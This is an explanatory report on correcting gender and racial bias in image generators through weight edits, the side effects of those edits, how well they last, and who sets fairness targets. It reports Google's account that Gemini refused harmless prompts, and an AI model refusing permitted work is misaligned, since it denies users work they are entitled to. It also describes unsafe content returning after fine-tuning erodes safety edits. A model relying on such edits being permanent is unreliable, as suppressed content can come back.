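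## What else does a correction change, and does it last?

Fine-tuning a model on the prosthesis library could teach it to draw prosthetic arms well but make it worse at drawing something else. The best measurements of such side effects come from weight edits that change the balance of women and men in pictures of people at work. An edit to one profession can overshoot the target balance, shift the balance in other professions, or upset the balance of another attribute. The damage builds up with more edits, and later training can weaken the correction.

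### Past the target

When Orgad and colleagues tuned TIME separately for each of 35 professions, seven overshot an even split between men and women by more than ten points. The share of women fell from 84.8% to 35.2% among teachers, but rose from 28.8% to 61.6% among lawyers and from 25.6% to 70.4% among tailors.

Teachers, lawyers and tailors still ended closer to an even split than before. Bakers, clerks, cooks, counselors, designers and supervisors ended further from it. All six had started within eight points of 50%, so it would have been better to leave them alone. With about 120 pictures per profession, chance can make two counts differ by roughly 12 points. That could explain the drop from 47% to 42% for bakers, but is unlikely to explain the drop from 52% to 34% for designers.

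Overshoot is hard to avoid because the share of women in the images depends so much on the prompt's wording. Orgad and colleagues got 76% women from "A painting of a designer" and 16% from "a designer laughing". An edit that makes designers more often male lowers the share of women for both prompts, so it can't bring both to 50%.

Whether a result counts as overshoot also depends on the standard. TIME's target was an even split, but most American schoolteachers are women, so compared with the actual workforce, the edit replaced a roughly accurate default with a wrong one.

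Users can correct an overshoot themselves if the model still follows explicit prompts. After edits toward men, prompts for "a female" member of the profession still gave women 99.7% of the time, compared with 100% before. After edits toward women, the success rate, presumably for prompts that asked for a man, fell from 94% to 88.4%. That nearly doubled the failure rate, from 6% to 11.6%, although Orgad and colleagues describe the two results as similar.

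### Neighboring professions

When Orgad and colleagues edited a model to show more women as software developers, its pictures of CEOs also showed more women. This side effect tended to be stronger between professions stereotyped as the same gender, which fits TIME's formula if such professions have overlapping embeddings.

Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that some people would welcome more women among the CEOs, but the extra shift makes it difficult to correct several professions in one model. With all 35 edits in place, the share of women among teachers fell to 25%, below the 35.2% when teachers were edited separately. Edits that made nurses and librarians more often male may have pushed teachers in the same direction. The combined test also used the same edit strength for every profession, which could also explain the drop.

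Gandikota and colleagues got a more extreme result when they used TIME on many professions at once. The imbalance score for counselors rose from 0.06 to 0.74, or from a split of about 53:47 to 87:13. UCE's preservation set reduced the problem, but counselors still ended at 0.40.

### Balancing two attributes at once

A model may associate a person's attributes, such as race and gender, with one another. Gandikota and colleagues generated 100 images for each of several short prompts. Men appeared in 48% of the images for "a black person" but in 96% of those for "a native american person". The paper doesn't specify whether these images came from an edited model, but in either case, an edit that changes the racial mix of a model's images may also change the gender mix.

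Suppose pictures of some profession show equal numbers of women and men, and an edit then gives five ethnic groups equal shares. If one group is 96% male and the other four are evenly split between women and men, men now make up 59% of the pictures, and only about one picture in 125 shows a woman from the first group. Counting gender and ethnicity separately can completely hide imbalances within groups. A model could draw equal numbers of women and men, and equal numbers of Black and white people, while making every woman white and every man Black.

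Adding an adjective to a prompt can change the gender balance of the images. Gandikota and colleagues found men in 50% of the images for "person" and 88% of those for "successful person". A developer who balances the images for "a lawyer" therefore can't assume that those for "a successful lawyer" are balanced too.

*MIST* (Yesiltepe, Akdemir and Yanardag, 2024) proposes a method of the same name for correcting several attributes together. It uses only CLIP's end-of-text marker, whose embedding summarizes the whole prompt. In a test on portraits, replacing only this marker with the one from another prompt could add lipstick, or change sex and ethnicity and add glasses all at once, while the rest of the picture stayed much the same.

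For a permanent edit, MIST compares the marker's embedding in an open prompt, such as "a CEO", with its embedding in an explicit one, such as "a female CEO". The difference between the two is a vector $\Delta$. A combination such as "a young Asian woman" needs only one such vector, and with $L$ combinations MIST looks for a new projection matrix $W$ that minimizes

$$\lVert W\,[\Delta_1\ \Delta_2\ \dots\ \Delta_L]\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert W-W_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

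The first part is small when the cross-attention layer treats the open and explicit markers alike. The second is the penalty on changes that TIME also uses. For a single difference, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W\Delta=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}\,W_{\text{old}}\,\Delta$$

so the edit shrinks the distinction between "a CEO" and "a female CEO" instead of copying one onto the other. In practice the program changes the matrix in steps. It generates 200 images at each step, classifies them with CLIP, and stops when the groups are about equal.

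For gender alone, the average imbalance score over 36 professions was 0.13 with MIST, 0.22 with UCE and 0.44 with TIME. Most of the UCE and TIME figures are identical to those in UCE's 2023 paper, so differences between the tests could explain some of the gap. MIST did worse on a few professions, including construction workers, where it scored 0.40 and UCE scored 0.06.

The evidence on spillover is indirect. Yesiltepe and colleagues measured how much the pixels changed in pictures of unedited professions after an edit, using the same seeds before and after. For CEOs, the average change was 55 with MIST, 100 with UCE and 112 with TIME, and MIST had the lowest figure for most professions. But pixels also change when the background does, so this doesn't show whether the balance of women and men shifted. The researchers define a measure of that shift but tabulate only the pixel changes.

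For combined attributes, Yesiltepe and colleagues generated 500 images per test and report that MIST made the groups appear about equally often in most cases. They compared it only with the unedited model, so it is unclear whether MIST handles combinations better than UCE. They also caution that CLIP classifies ethnicity unreliably. Two sexes and six ethnic groups make 12 combinations, or about 42 images each, so a few dozen misclassified faces could change the result considerably.

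MIST may also make explicit prompts less effective if a layer hardly distinguishes "a CEO" from "a female CEO". The word "female" still has its own embedding, which may be enough to prevent this, but the published tests use open prompts and so don't measure it.

### When edits pile up

Gandikota and colleagues tested how many edits a model can take by using UCE to erase artists' styles from Stable Diffusion. They started with 1,000 artists, erased the styles of some and protected the rest. The table shows the effect on pictures of everyday scenes. A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is better, and so is a higher caption score. The last column shows how different each picture looks from the one the unedited model makes with the same prompt and seed.

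| Styles erased | Styles protected | FID | Caption score | Change per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 14.5 | 31.3 | – |
| 1 | 999 | 14.4 | 31.4 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 950 | 15.1 | 31.2 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 900 | 15.1 | 30.1 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 500 | 72.4 | 21.1 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 85.5 | 16.8 | 0.47 |

Somewhere between 100 and 500 erasures, the model stopped producing good pictures of subjects unrelated to the artists. Individual pictures had started to change long before that, while the FID still looked normal. A developer who checks only average quality, as measured by FID, would notice the damage late.

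This test doesn't show how many corrections are safe. As more styles were erased, fewer were protected, so the collapse could come from the extra edits, the missing protection or both. Erasure also uses the same target, "art", for every artist, whereas corrections need many different targets. When Xiong and colleagues used UCE to correct 140 misinterpreted names, the FID reached 138, worse than after 1,000 erased styles. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but 100 harmless erasures don't guarantee that 100 corrections would also be harmless.

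Protecting other concepts matters even when there are few edits. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists, varied the number of protected artists, and looked at 100 others on neither list. The styles of those 100 stayed almost unchanged only when at least 500 artists were protected.

ACE, the 2025 method by Wang and colleagues, is designed to prevent such damage by allowing only changes that have no effect on the protected embeddings. After 1,000 erasures, it had damaged the model much less than UCE had. The caption score fell from 31.4 to 29.2 with ACE and to 22.1 with UCE, while the FID rose from 14.4 to 47.4 with ACE and to 69.2 with UCE. The paper's title refers to editing "without Performance Degradation", and the text describes the pictures as indistinguishable from the original model's, but the FID more than tripled, which contradicts both claims.

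Wang and colleagues also tested subjects closely related to the erased one. After erasing "driver", for example, they generated 500 pictures of trucks and counted how many a classifier recognized. It recognized 79% before the edit, 55% after ACE and 5.5% after UCE. The averages for eight such objects were 88%, 53% and 3.5%. The worst result was for horns, which fell from 99% to 11% even with ACE.

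There is less evidence on corrections than on erasure. Across five professions, the average gender imbalance was 0.73 in the original model, 0.17 after UCE and 0.12 after ACE. Wang and colleagues don't report how those corrections affected other subjects. ACE probably has an advantage there too, since it protects embeddings in the same way as it does during erasure, but the large gains in the tables are for erasure.

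A correction can also change how often each group appears without changing the model's underlying associations. *BIASMAP* (Chakraborty, Che and colleagues, 2025) used UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and generated 100 pictures for each of 20 occupations. The average gap between the shares of men and women fell from 59 points to 25. The study also mapped which parts of each picture the model linked most strongly to gender and which to the profession. The overlap between these areas hardly changed, from 0.363 to 0.352 on a scale from 0 to 1.

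Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that gender and profession remain entangled inside the model. They may be right, but the overlap between the two is weak evidence, because a person's face and clothes naturally show both. Their method reduced the overlap to 0.215 but still left a gap of 48 points between men and women. If the old association does remain after an edit, later training might bring it back.

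### Does a correction survive further training?

People who download an open model often fine-tune it, for example to draw in a particular style. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* tests how this affects earlier edits. The researchers edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with UCE and ReFACT, SDXL with ReFACT, and FLUX.1-schnell with UCE. They left out UCE on SDXL because it often produced chaotic, noisy pictures.

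They then fine-tuned the edited models, mostly on 1,220 captioned pictures in the style of the manga series *Naruto*. They compared full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, with LoRA and its variant DoRA. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 they also tried DreamBooth, which teaches a model a specific object or pet from three to five photos.

The edits that removed unsafe content, such as nudity and violence, faded most clearly. People judged the pictures from 50 prompts that had previously produced such content. The table shows how many of the 50 pictures they judged unsafe. The study doesn't name the fine-tuning method for FLUX.

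| Model and fine-tuning | Original model | Edited | Edited, then fine-tuned | Fine-tuned without the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4, full | 10 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| SD 1.4, LoRA | 10 | 2 | 11 | 14 |
| SD 1.4, DoRA | 10 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 11 | 3 | 7 | 9 |

In every row, the fine-tuned model with the edit was at most slightly safer than the one without it. The numbers are small enough that a rise from 2 to 8 could be chance, though a rise from 2 to 11 is unlikely to be. Stable Diffusion's separate safety filter blacked out seven of the edited model's pictures but none after full fine-tuning or DoRA, so some of the increase may come from pictures that the filter would previously have hidden.

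The removed content could return even when the training pictures didn't show it. In one example, the researchers saved a picture every 100 steps while they trained an edited model with DoRA. By step 800, the *Naruto* style had appeared and the man in the picture was no longer wearing a shirt. Evidently UCE had made the content harder to generate without deleting it. The study also cites a 2024 paper by Kim, Choi and colleagues on preventing suppressed concepts from re-emerging after fine-tuning.

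ReFACT's edits to roles and appearances lasted better in Stable Diffusion 1.4. After fine-tuning with LoRA, 82% to 84% of the pictures still showed the new version, as did 75% to 82% after DoRA. For example, "The Prince of Wales" still produced Prince William. ReFACT's developers had measured 93% on a similar set of edits without fine-tuning. In SDXL, the success rates after fine-tuning ranged from 17% to 49%, but ReFACT's edits to that model were already fairly weak before fine-tuning.

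The results for gender are harder to interpret. The study defines its score as the distance from an even split, so 0 means perfect balance. The average score over six professions was 0.55 after UCE and between 0.49 and 0.61 after fine-tuning, so it changed little. By the study's definition, the largest "degradation" in the paper, from 0.53 to 0.24 for teachers after LoRA, would be an improvement.

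The numbers make more sense as the share of one gender, because the edited score of 0.50 for CEOs would then be an even split. On that assumption, the average imbalance was 0.58 in the original model, 0.09 after the edit, and between 0.19 and 0.28 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would then have undone between a fifth and two fifths of the correction. These fractions are rough because the study describes using 30 pictures per profession, and with so few, even a perfectly balanced model would show an imbalance of about 0.15 by chance.

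DreamBooth changed the scores least, by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.115 for each of the other methods. This is unsurprising, since the study describes DreamBooth as adding one new word and freezing the rest of the model. The abstract calls UCE more durable than ReFACT, but the results section describes ReFACT's edits as less sensitive to fine-tuning than UCE's gender corrections. The researchers used the two methods for different kinds of edit, so the data can't show which is more durable in general.

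An edit can fade even if the weights it changed stay the same. According to the study's main text, LoRA and DoRA trained only the text encoder, although according to an appendix they did the opposite. UCE edits the image network, but its edits give the corrected result only for the embeddings the editor used. In the two-number example with the blue roses, if training the encoder lowered the overlap between the new and old embeddings of "roses" from 1 to 0.6, the roses would get only 60% of the original change.

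The study recommends editing again after fine-tuning. A closed-form edit is quick to compute, but repeating it without checking the model first could overshoot, since part of the first correction may remain. UCE's loop partly avoids this because it counts the people in new pictures before adjusting anything.

### A test before release

These results suggest that a developer should compare images from the old and new models before releasing a corrected model. If the correction is meant to give a mixture of women and men for "a surgeon", for example, the developer would run the same prompts and seeds through both models.

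| Part of the test | Example prompts | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | "a surgeon", "a painting of a surgeon", "a successful surgeon" | The share of women for each wording, as well as the average |
| Related subjects | "a physician", "a nurse", "a dentist" | Any shift from the old model |
| Unrelated subjects | "a farmer", "a bowl of fruit" | Changes in content and quality |
| Explicit contrary prompts | "a male surgeon", "a female nurse" | How often the picture matches the prompt |
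| Combined attributes | "a surgeon", "an elderly Black surgeon" | The balance of women and men within each age and ethnic group |

Some prompts determine who should appear in the image, and a correction should preserve that. After Orgad and colleagues used TIME to balance gender for "physician", "a pregnant doctor" still produced only women. Tests for this should also include prompts about historical groups.

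The number of pictures needed depends on the size of the effect. With 100 pictures per prompt, chance can move a share by about ten points in either direction, which is precise enough to detect the change seen for teachers. Detecting a smaller loss, such as a rise in failures on explicit prompts from 6% to 11.6%, would take about 400 pictures from each model. If a model is equally likely to show each of 12 combinations of sex and ethnicity, 500 pictures will include about 42 of each on average, but chance could easily put the count for one group anywhere from 30 to 54.

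If CLIP guided the edit, people or a different classifier should do the counting. The developer should include some related subjects that were not on the preservation list, because the listed ones will look better than the rest.

Developers should rerun the whole test after every update, including fine-tuning for a new style, another batch of edits, a new text encoder, or a change to the program that rewrites prompts. The last two can alter the embeddings that reach the edited layers. The tools used to correct a model can also insert false depictions, so people who download an edited model have a reason to run the test themselves.

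## Who decides what the right picture is, and what happened when companies corrected generators in use?

A test before release needs a target. If a developer wants pictures of "a surgeon" to show both women and men, someone has to decide what proportion of each is right, and measuring the model can't determine that.

### Four targets for "a doctor"

*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a program that has the user choose a target explicitly. The language model GPT-4o then supplies percentages and rewrites the prompt for each group. If a group's share is $q_i$ and the user wants $N$ pictures, the program requests about $q_iN$ pictures with a prompt that names that group.

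In the paper's example for "a doctor", GPT-4o returns 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. The categories suggest that these are US figures. Because the figures come from a language model, which rated its own confidence at 0.82, they can illustrate the choice of target but can't replace workforce statistics. With these figures as the target, 5.8% of the generated doctors would be Black. Equal shares for the four groups would raise that to 25%, and a target halfway between the two, which Nizam and Davis also define, would raise it to 15.4%.

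Equal shares guarantee that no listed group disappears. A target that is accurate over thousands of pictures can make a group almost invisible to any one user, because users see only a few pictures at a time. If a user asked for four doctors, the program's rounding would turn GPT-4o's percentages into two White doctors, one Asian doctor, one from the "other" group and no Black doctor every time. If the program picked groups at random instead, only about one batch in five would include a Black doctor.

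But equal shares can mislead people about the profession. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which pictures changed people's beliefs about how common different groups are in real life. Someone who saw only balanced pictures might conclude that medicine is far more open than it is. What counts as equal also depends on the categories chosen. Splitting "Asian" into East Asian and South Asian would raise the combined Asian share from 25% to 40%.

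Anyone can check national workforce figures, and they roughly match the doctors a patient would meet. However, they preserve the effects of past exclusion, and an English prompt doesn't show which country the user has in mind.

Even Nizam and Davis don't always use available statistics. For "a person suspected of a crime", they reject arrest records as a target because the records partly reflect policing patterns, and use equal shares of six skin types instead. A critic could reply that the figures for doctors partly reflect unequal access to medical school. The two cases seem to differ in how much harm the resulting picture would do, which is a value judgment that statistics can't settle.

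Global figures suit a product with users everywhere and avoid treating one country as the norm. But they could describe either the world's population or the world's doctors, and the two differ because some regions have far more doctors per person. American racial categories also fit many countries badly. Hardly any hospital has staff who resemble the world as a whole, so a global mixture would look wrong in a picture of a Finnish or Kenyan clinic.

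The fourth option is to let users choose the target. A hospital in Nairobi making a recruitment poster and a teacher preparing a lesson on American medicine want different pictures, and neither has to accept the other's target. Nizam and Davis's program also keeps a record of the target, GPT-4o's confidence and its sources.

However, someone who doesn't know that the default is skewed has no reason to change it, so the company still has to choose a default. Users can also choose a target that shuts people out. As a stress test, Nizam and Davis set a target for high-status jobs of 80% Black, 10% Indian, 5% White and 5% Asian people. The darkest of the six skin types then appeared in 43 of 50 pictures. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that the same setting could exclude any other group just as easily.

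For a program that rewrites prompts, a stated default that users can override seems the best of these options. Editing a model's weights can't offer that override, because a set of weights has one default at a time. The developer has to choose for everyone, which is a reason not to treat an exact share as the correct one. Most people could probably agree that women shouldn't be nearly absent from pictures of surgeons, even if they disagree about whether the right share is 30% or 50%.

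A target also needs a limit beyond which the model fails. For example, a developer might decide in advance that women must appear in 35% to 65% of the pictures for "a surgeon". Smith and colleagues call this "threshold fairness". They find that most research stops at "target fairness", which measures the distance from an ideal without setting a limit.

Choosing a target doesn't ensure that the model reaches it. With equal shares as the target, Nizam and Davis raised the share of the two darkest skin types in high-status jobs from under 2% to 30%. But their prompts named racial groups while their software measured skin tone, so the result doesn't show that the groups appeared in the requested proportions. With EntiGen, an earlier method that also changes prompts, 78% of the people in high-status jobs had one of those two skin types. The paper attributes this to the fact that asking for dark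 skin changes the pictures a lot, while asking for light skin, already the default in these jobs, changes them very little.

### OpenAI's correction of DALL·E 2

OpenAI chose the world's population as the target for how diverse DALL·E 2's pictures of people should be. On July 18, 2022 (ForkLog, *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2*, 2022), it announced a new technique to make the pictures better reflect that diversity. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the technique works "at the system level" when a prompt describes a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". After the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

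The announcement doesn't explain how the technique works or give the number of users who took part or the starting rate, so "12 times" could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The measure also doesn't match the goal. Users judged whether the pictures looked diverse, and a system that greatly overrepresented some groups could score as well as one that matched the world's population.

The phrase "system level" suggests that OpenAI changed something around the image model rather than the model itself, but the announcement doesn't confirm this. Nothing in it indicates that OpenAI edited the model's weights.

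OpenAI has been more specific about its training data. Its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering the data unexpectedly created or amplified the model's biases toward certain demographics. The company then tried to keep the filtered model from being more biased than an unfiltered one would have been, a modest target that doesn't assume the unfiltered model was right. For the next model, the *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes replacing some broad filters for sexual and violent images with narrower ones, partly to reduce a bias against generating women.

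### Google's suspension of Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024 Google added image generation to its Gemini app, using the Imagen 2 model. Users soon found that it drew Black Vikings and Asian Nazis without being asked to (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025, *Fact-or-Fair*). On February 22, about three weeks after the launch, Fortune reported that Google had paused the feature (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

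Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but this "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Google turned off pictures of people while it worked on both problems.

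In his account, Raghavan doesn't specify what Google tuned. "Tuning" can mean further training, which changes a model's weights, or adjusting instructions or settings. He promises "extensive testing" before pictures of people return, but doesn't describe the tests or set a standard for passing them.

Neither company reported a weight edit, but one could repeat Google's first fault. A mixture of people that suits "a firefighter" may be wrong for a particular time and place, and an edit to "soldier" with TIME or UCE would probably also affect "a German soldier in 1943". Someone making the edit can protect some historical phrases by listing them, but can't list them all.

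Editing the key and value projections changes what the model draws but not whether the app accepts a request, so it would not cause refusals like these. Google could also stop its own service for everyone at once, which the developer of a downloadable model can't do.

### What diversity instructions do to history

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often diversity instructions make historical pictures wrong. Its benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each entry names a historical event and a group of participants, and records which races or genders took part and which were in the majority. GPT-4o proposed the events and labeled them using passages from Wikipedia. Two people checked a sample of 130 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

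The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to depict the participants, with and without a diversity instruction. They requested people "from diverse racial groups" in one instruction and stated in another that anyone could have the role regardless of skin color or race. Software then assigned each face to one of seven racial groups.

One of the scores is the share of the seven groups that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. If all the participants were white and the picture also shows a Black and an East Asian person, five of the seven groups are right, for a score of 71%. The table shows this score for DALL·E 3, along with the average number of excess groups per picture, calculated from the published percentages.

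| Prompt | Groups correctly shown or left out | Excess groups |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "Diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| "Irrespective of" race | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| "Irrespective of" race, plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 1.0 |

The instructions clearly made the pictures less accurate, but the pictures were already poor without them. DALL·E 3's own prompt revision may account for part of the error in the first row, since OpenAI designed it to vary people's skin tones. The software that classified the faces also makes mistakes. Stable Diffusion's score fell less, from 63.7% to 60.8% with one instruction and 58.6% with the other.

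In the study, divergence from the true level of diversity increased by an average of 181.66% for DALL·E 3. That average combines two increases for race, of about 50% and 63%, with two for gender, both above 300%. The gender increases are so large mainly because the starting value was small. One row of gender results is also identical for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion, which looks like a copying error. The race results are therefore a better guide to the size of the problem.

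To reduce the errors, Wan and colleagues had a language model look up who took part in the event and add this to the prompt. This raised accuracy above the level measured without any diversity instruction, as the last row shows. The test somewhat favors this method, because the method retrieves facts from Wikipedia the same way the researchers did to label the benchmark. Simply telling the language model to think step by step helped less. In some cases the model correctly identified the participants as all men but still followed the diversity instruction.

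The "tax" is partly a matter of arithmetic. Huang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 study, consider a question with $k$ possible answers, one of them correct. If a model gives the correct answer with frequency $a$, the evenness of its answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, can't exceed

$$g_k(a)=-\frac{1-a}{\log k}\,\log\frac{1-a}{k-1}-\frac{a\log a}{\log k}$$

With four groups, a model that is right 25% of the time can spread its answers evenly among them and score 1. The highest possible score falls to 0.52 at 80% accuracy and to 0 at 100%.

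This limit applies when the same questions test both accuracy and variety. A model can still be accurate about the men who signed a treaty in 1648 and produce varied pictures of "a doctor". But the two kinds of prompt are hard to tell apart, and researchers disagree about where the line falls. Huang and colleagues treat a portrait of a person "representing the highest" crime rate as a question of fact, and a portrait of someone likely to shoplift as a case for variety. The first choice is odd because a rate describes a group, and no single face can depict it. Nizam and Davis decided that statistics were the wrong target for very similar prompts about crime.

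Models also get history wrong without diversity instructions. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) generated 30,000 pictures with three open models, using prompts such as "A person listening to music in the 18th century". They report implausible mixtures of race and gender, and anachronisms such as headphones in the 18th century and a laptop in the 1930s. Their standard for judging the people is weaker than their standard for the objects, because it relies on a language model's estimates and the prompts don't name a country, so there is hardly a right answer about race.

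Prompting barely changed one style failure they found. Stable Diffusion XL drew 93% of its 17th-century scenes as engravings, and still drew 83% that way when the researchers explicitly asked for photorealism.

Some developers of debiasing methods now test for historical errors. *FairImagen* (2025) includes prompts whose subjects were historically of one gender and reports that its own method kept that gender, while the rival FairPrompt drew too many women. OpenAI has tested for the same kind of error with prompts such as "The founding fathers".

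### Should the people in the picture decide?

Most of this disagreement concerns open prompts. When a prompt asks for a Black doctor, nearly everyone agrees that the picture should show one. Smith and colleagues call the standard for such prompts performance parity, meaning that a model should draw every group equally well. This standard requires no population statistics. When prompting can't fix a misrepresentation, the harder question is what a good picture of the subject looks like.

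One answer is that the people depicted should decide, because they notice errors that others miss. In eight focus groups reported in *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024), 25 disabled people found that image models kept reducing disabilities to a few stereotypes. Automatic measures are a poor substitute for their judgment. Thieme and colleagues cite research in which common measures penalized accurate pictures of assistive devices and rewarded wrong ones, such as a Braille display drawn as paper.

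For their own study, the researchers worked with a Kenyan organization for people with vision impairments and two organizations for people with dwarfism, one in Kenya and one in the United States. A representative of each organization first chose about ten pictures that showed the community well and explained why. The representatives then selected the main themes, consulted members and built a library of pictures. Each representative also rated about 300 AI-generated pictures.

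One of those pictures showed a teacher of short stature on a stool at a blackboard. The Kenyan representative objected that the teacher looked like a child in uniform. She also said the stool was unsafe, because the stools her community uses have a second step that helps prevent falls. A general-purpose test would probably have checked only whether the picture contained a stool.

One objection to letting communities decide is that their members disagree. At a workshop in Nairobi, city residents with vision impairments worried that pictures of blind people in rural settings would reinforce stereotypes, but they also recognized that leaving those pictures out would exclude rural members, none of whom were at the workshop. The representative proposed consulting rural members. On later visits to rural areas, he was surprised to meet many blind farmers, and he added farming to the library.

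The two dwarfism organizations differed even in what they called their members, with the Kenyan representative preferring "people of short stature" and the American "people with dwarfism". The American representative also wanted some pictures to show strangers staring, because this still happens and leaving it out would make life look better than it is. Others might reasonably prefer pictures of a world in which nobody stares.

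The people consulted may also not represent the whole community. The American organization has more than 7,500 members, but its consultation involved board members and committee chairs, and nobody represented its LGBTQ members. The Kenyan organization consulted 57 people of short stature but no elderly members. A library of 400 pictures can't represent everyone either, because there are about 400 types of dwarfism and an equal division would leave about one picture for each.

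The Valuable 500, a business partnership for disability inclusion, acknowledges in its definition of authentic representation that people disagree about language and models of disability. Such disagreements weaken the case for a single approved picture, but they don't make outsiders better judges. Nobody in the study by Thieme and colleagues defended wrong body proportions or devices that wouldn't work. A developer could correct those errors and keep several kinds of picture where the community is divided, such as blind people in offices and blind people on farms.

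Communities can't settle every question about what the right picture is, however. For the prompt "a doctor", it isn't clear which community to ask, since doctors, patients and the groups missing from the pictures all have an interest. Asking a community works best for pictures of how a particular group looks and lives, as in the prosthesis library, although its makers also had to choose which lives to show.

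### Edits that users cannot see

Whoever sets the standard, users can't see a weight edit or turn it off, and one batch of pictures is very weak evidence that anything has changed. Suppose an edit raises the share of women among CEOs from 30% to 50%. Someone who asks for four pictures of a CEO would get four men 24% of the time before the edit and 6% afterward.

This is a drawback of weight edits, but unedited models have hidden influences too. Users of DALL·E 2 couldn't see how OpenAI had filtered its training data, and OpenAI didn't expect the filtering to affect demographics. An edit is at least deliberate, so the developer knows what it was supposed to change and can publish that. Users can also still ask for a male CEO, unless the edit has weakened the effect of explicit prompts.

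A good disclosure would state the target, who chose it and why, and the source of any statistics. It would also list the edited and protected concepts and include results from the same tests before and after the edit, including the failures. Nizam and Davis save some of this information for every rewritten prompt. A weight edit needs only one such record per model version, since the same change applies to every request.

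Each edited model should also have its own version name. Otherwise a researcher who repeats an audit can't tell whether a different result comes from chance or from a new edit, and an artist can't find out why a familiar prompt now gives different pictures.

Edits made with TIME and UCE are, in principle, simple to undo. If $W$ is the old matrix and $W'$ is the new one, the edit is the difference $\Delta W=W'-W$. A developer can publish these differences as a separate file, and anyone with the edited model can subtract them. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the file would be small because these matrices contain few of the model's weights.

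If someone has fine-tuned the edited model, subtracting $\Delta W$ no longer restores the original. If a developer has made a second edit, the formula computed it for weights that included the first, so it may not work as intended after the first is removed. It is safer to keep the original model and recompute the edits that are still wanted. With a hosted model, users can go back only if the company keeps the old version available.

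OpenAI and Google have published partial answers. OpenAI's 2022 announcement gives a broad target and one result, and Raghavan's post explains a failure, but neither sets a tolerance nor describes the mechanism. OpenAI's later figures for GPT-4o are more useful because they compare it with DALL·E 3 on the same kinds of prompt, both for "a doctor" and for historical groups. OpenAI has published a system card for Images 2.0 but not the model's basic design.

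GPT-4o drew a smaller share of men than DALL·E 3 for open prompts, but an outsider can't tell whether the drop came from the training data, the prompt revision or a deliberate change to the weights. The revised prompts that some companies show to programmers can't reveal such a change either.
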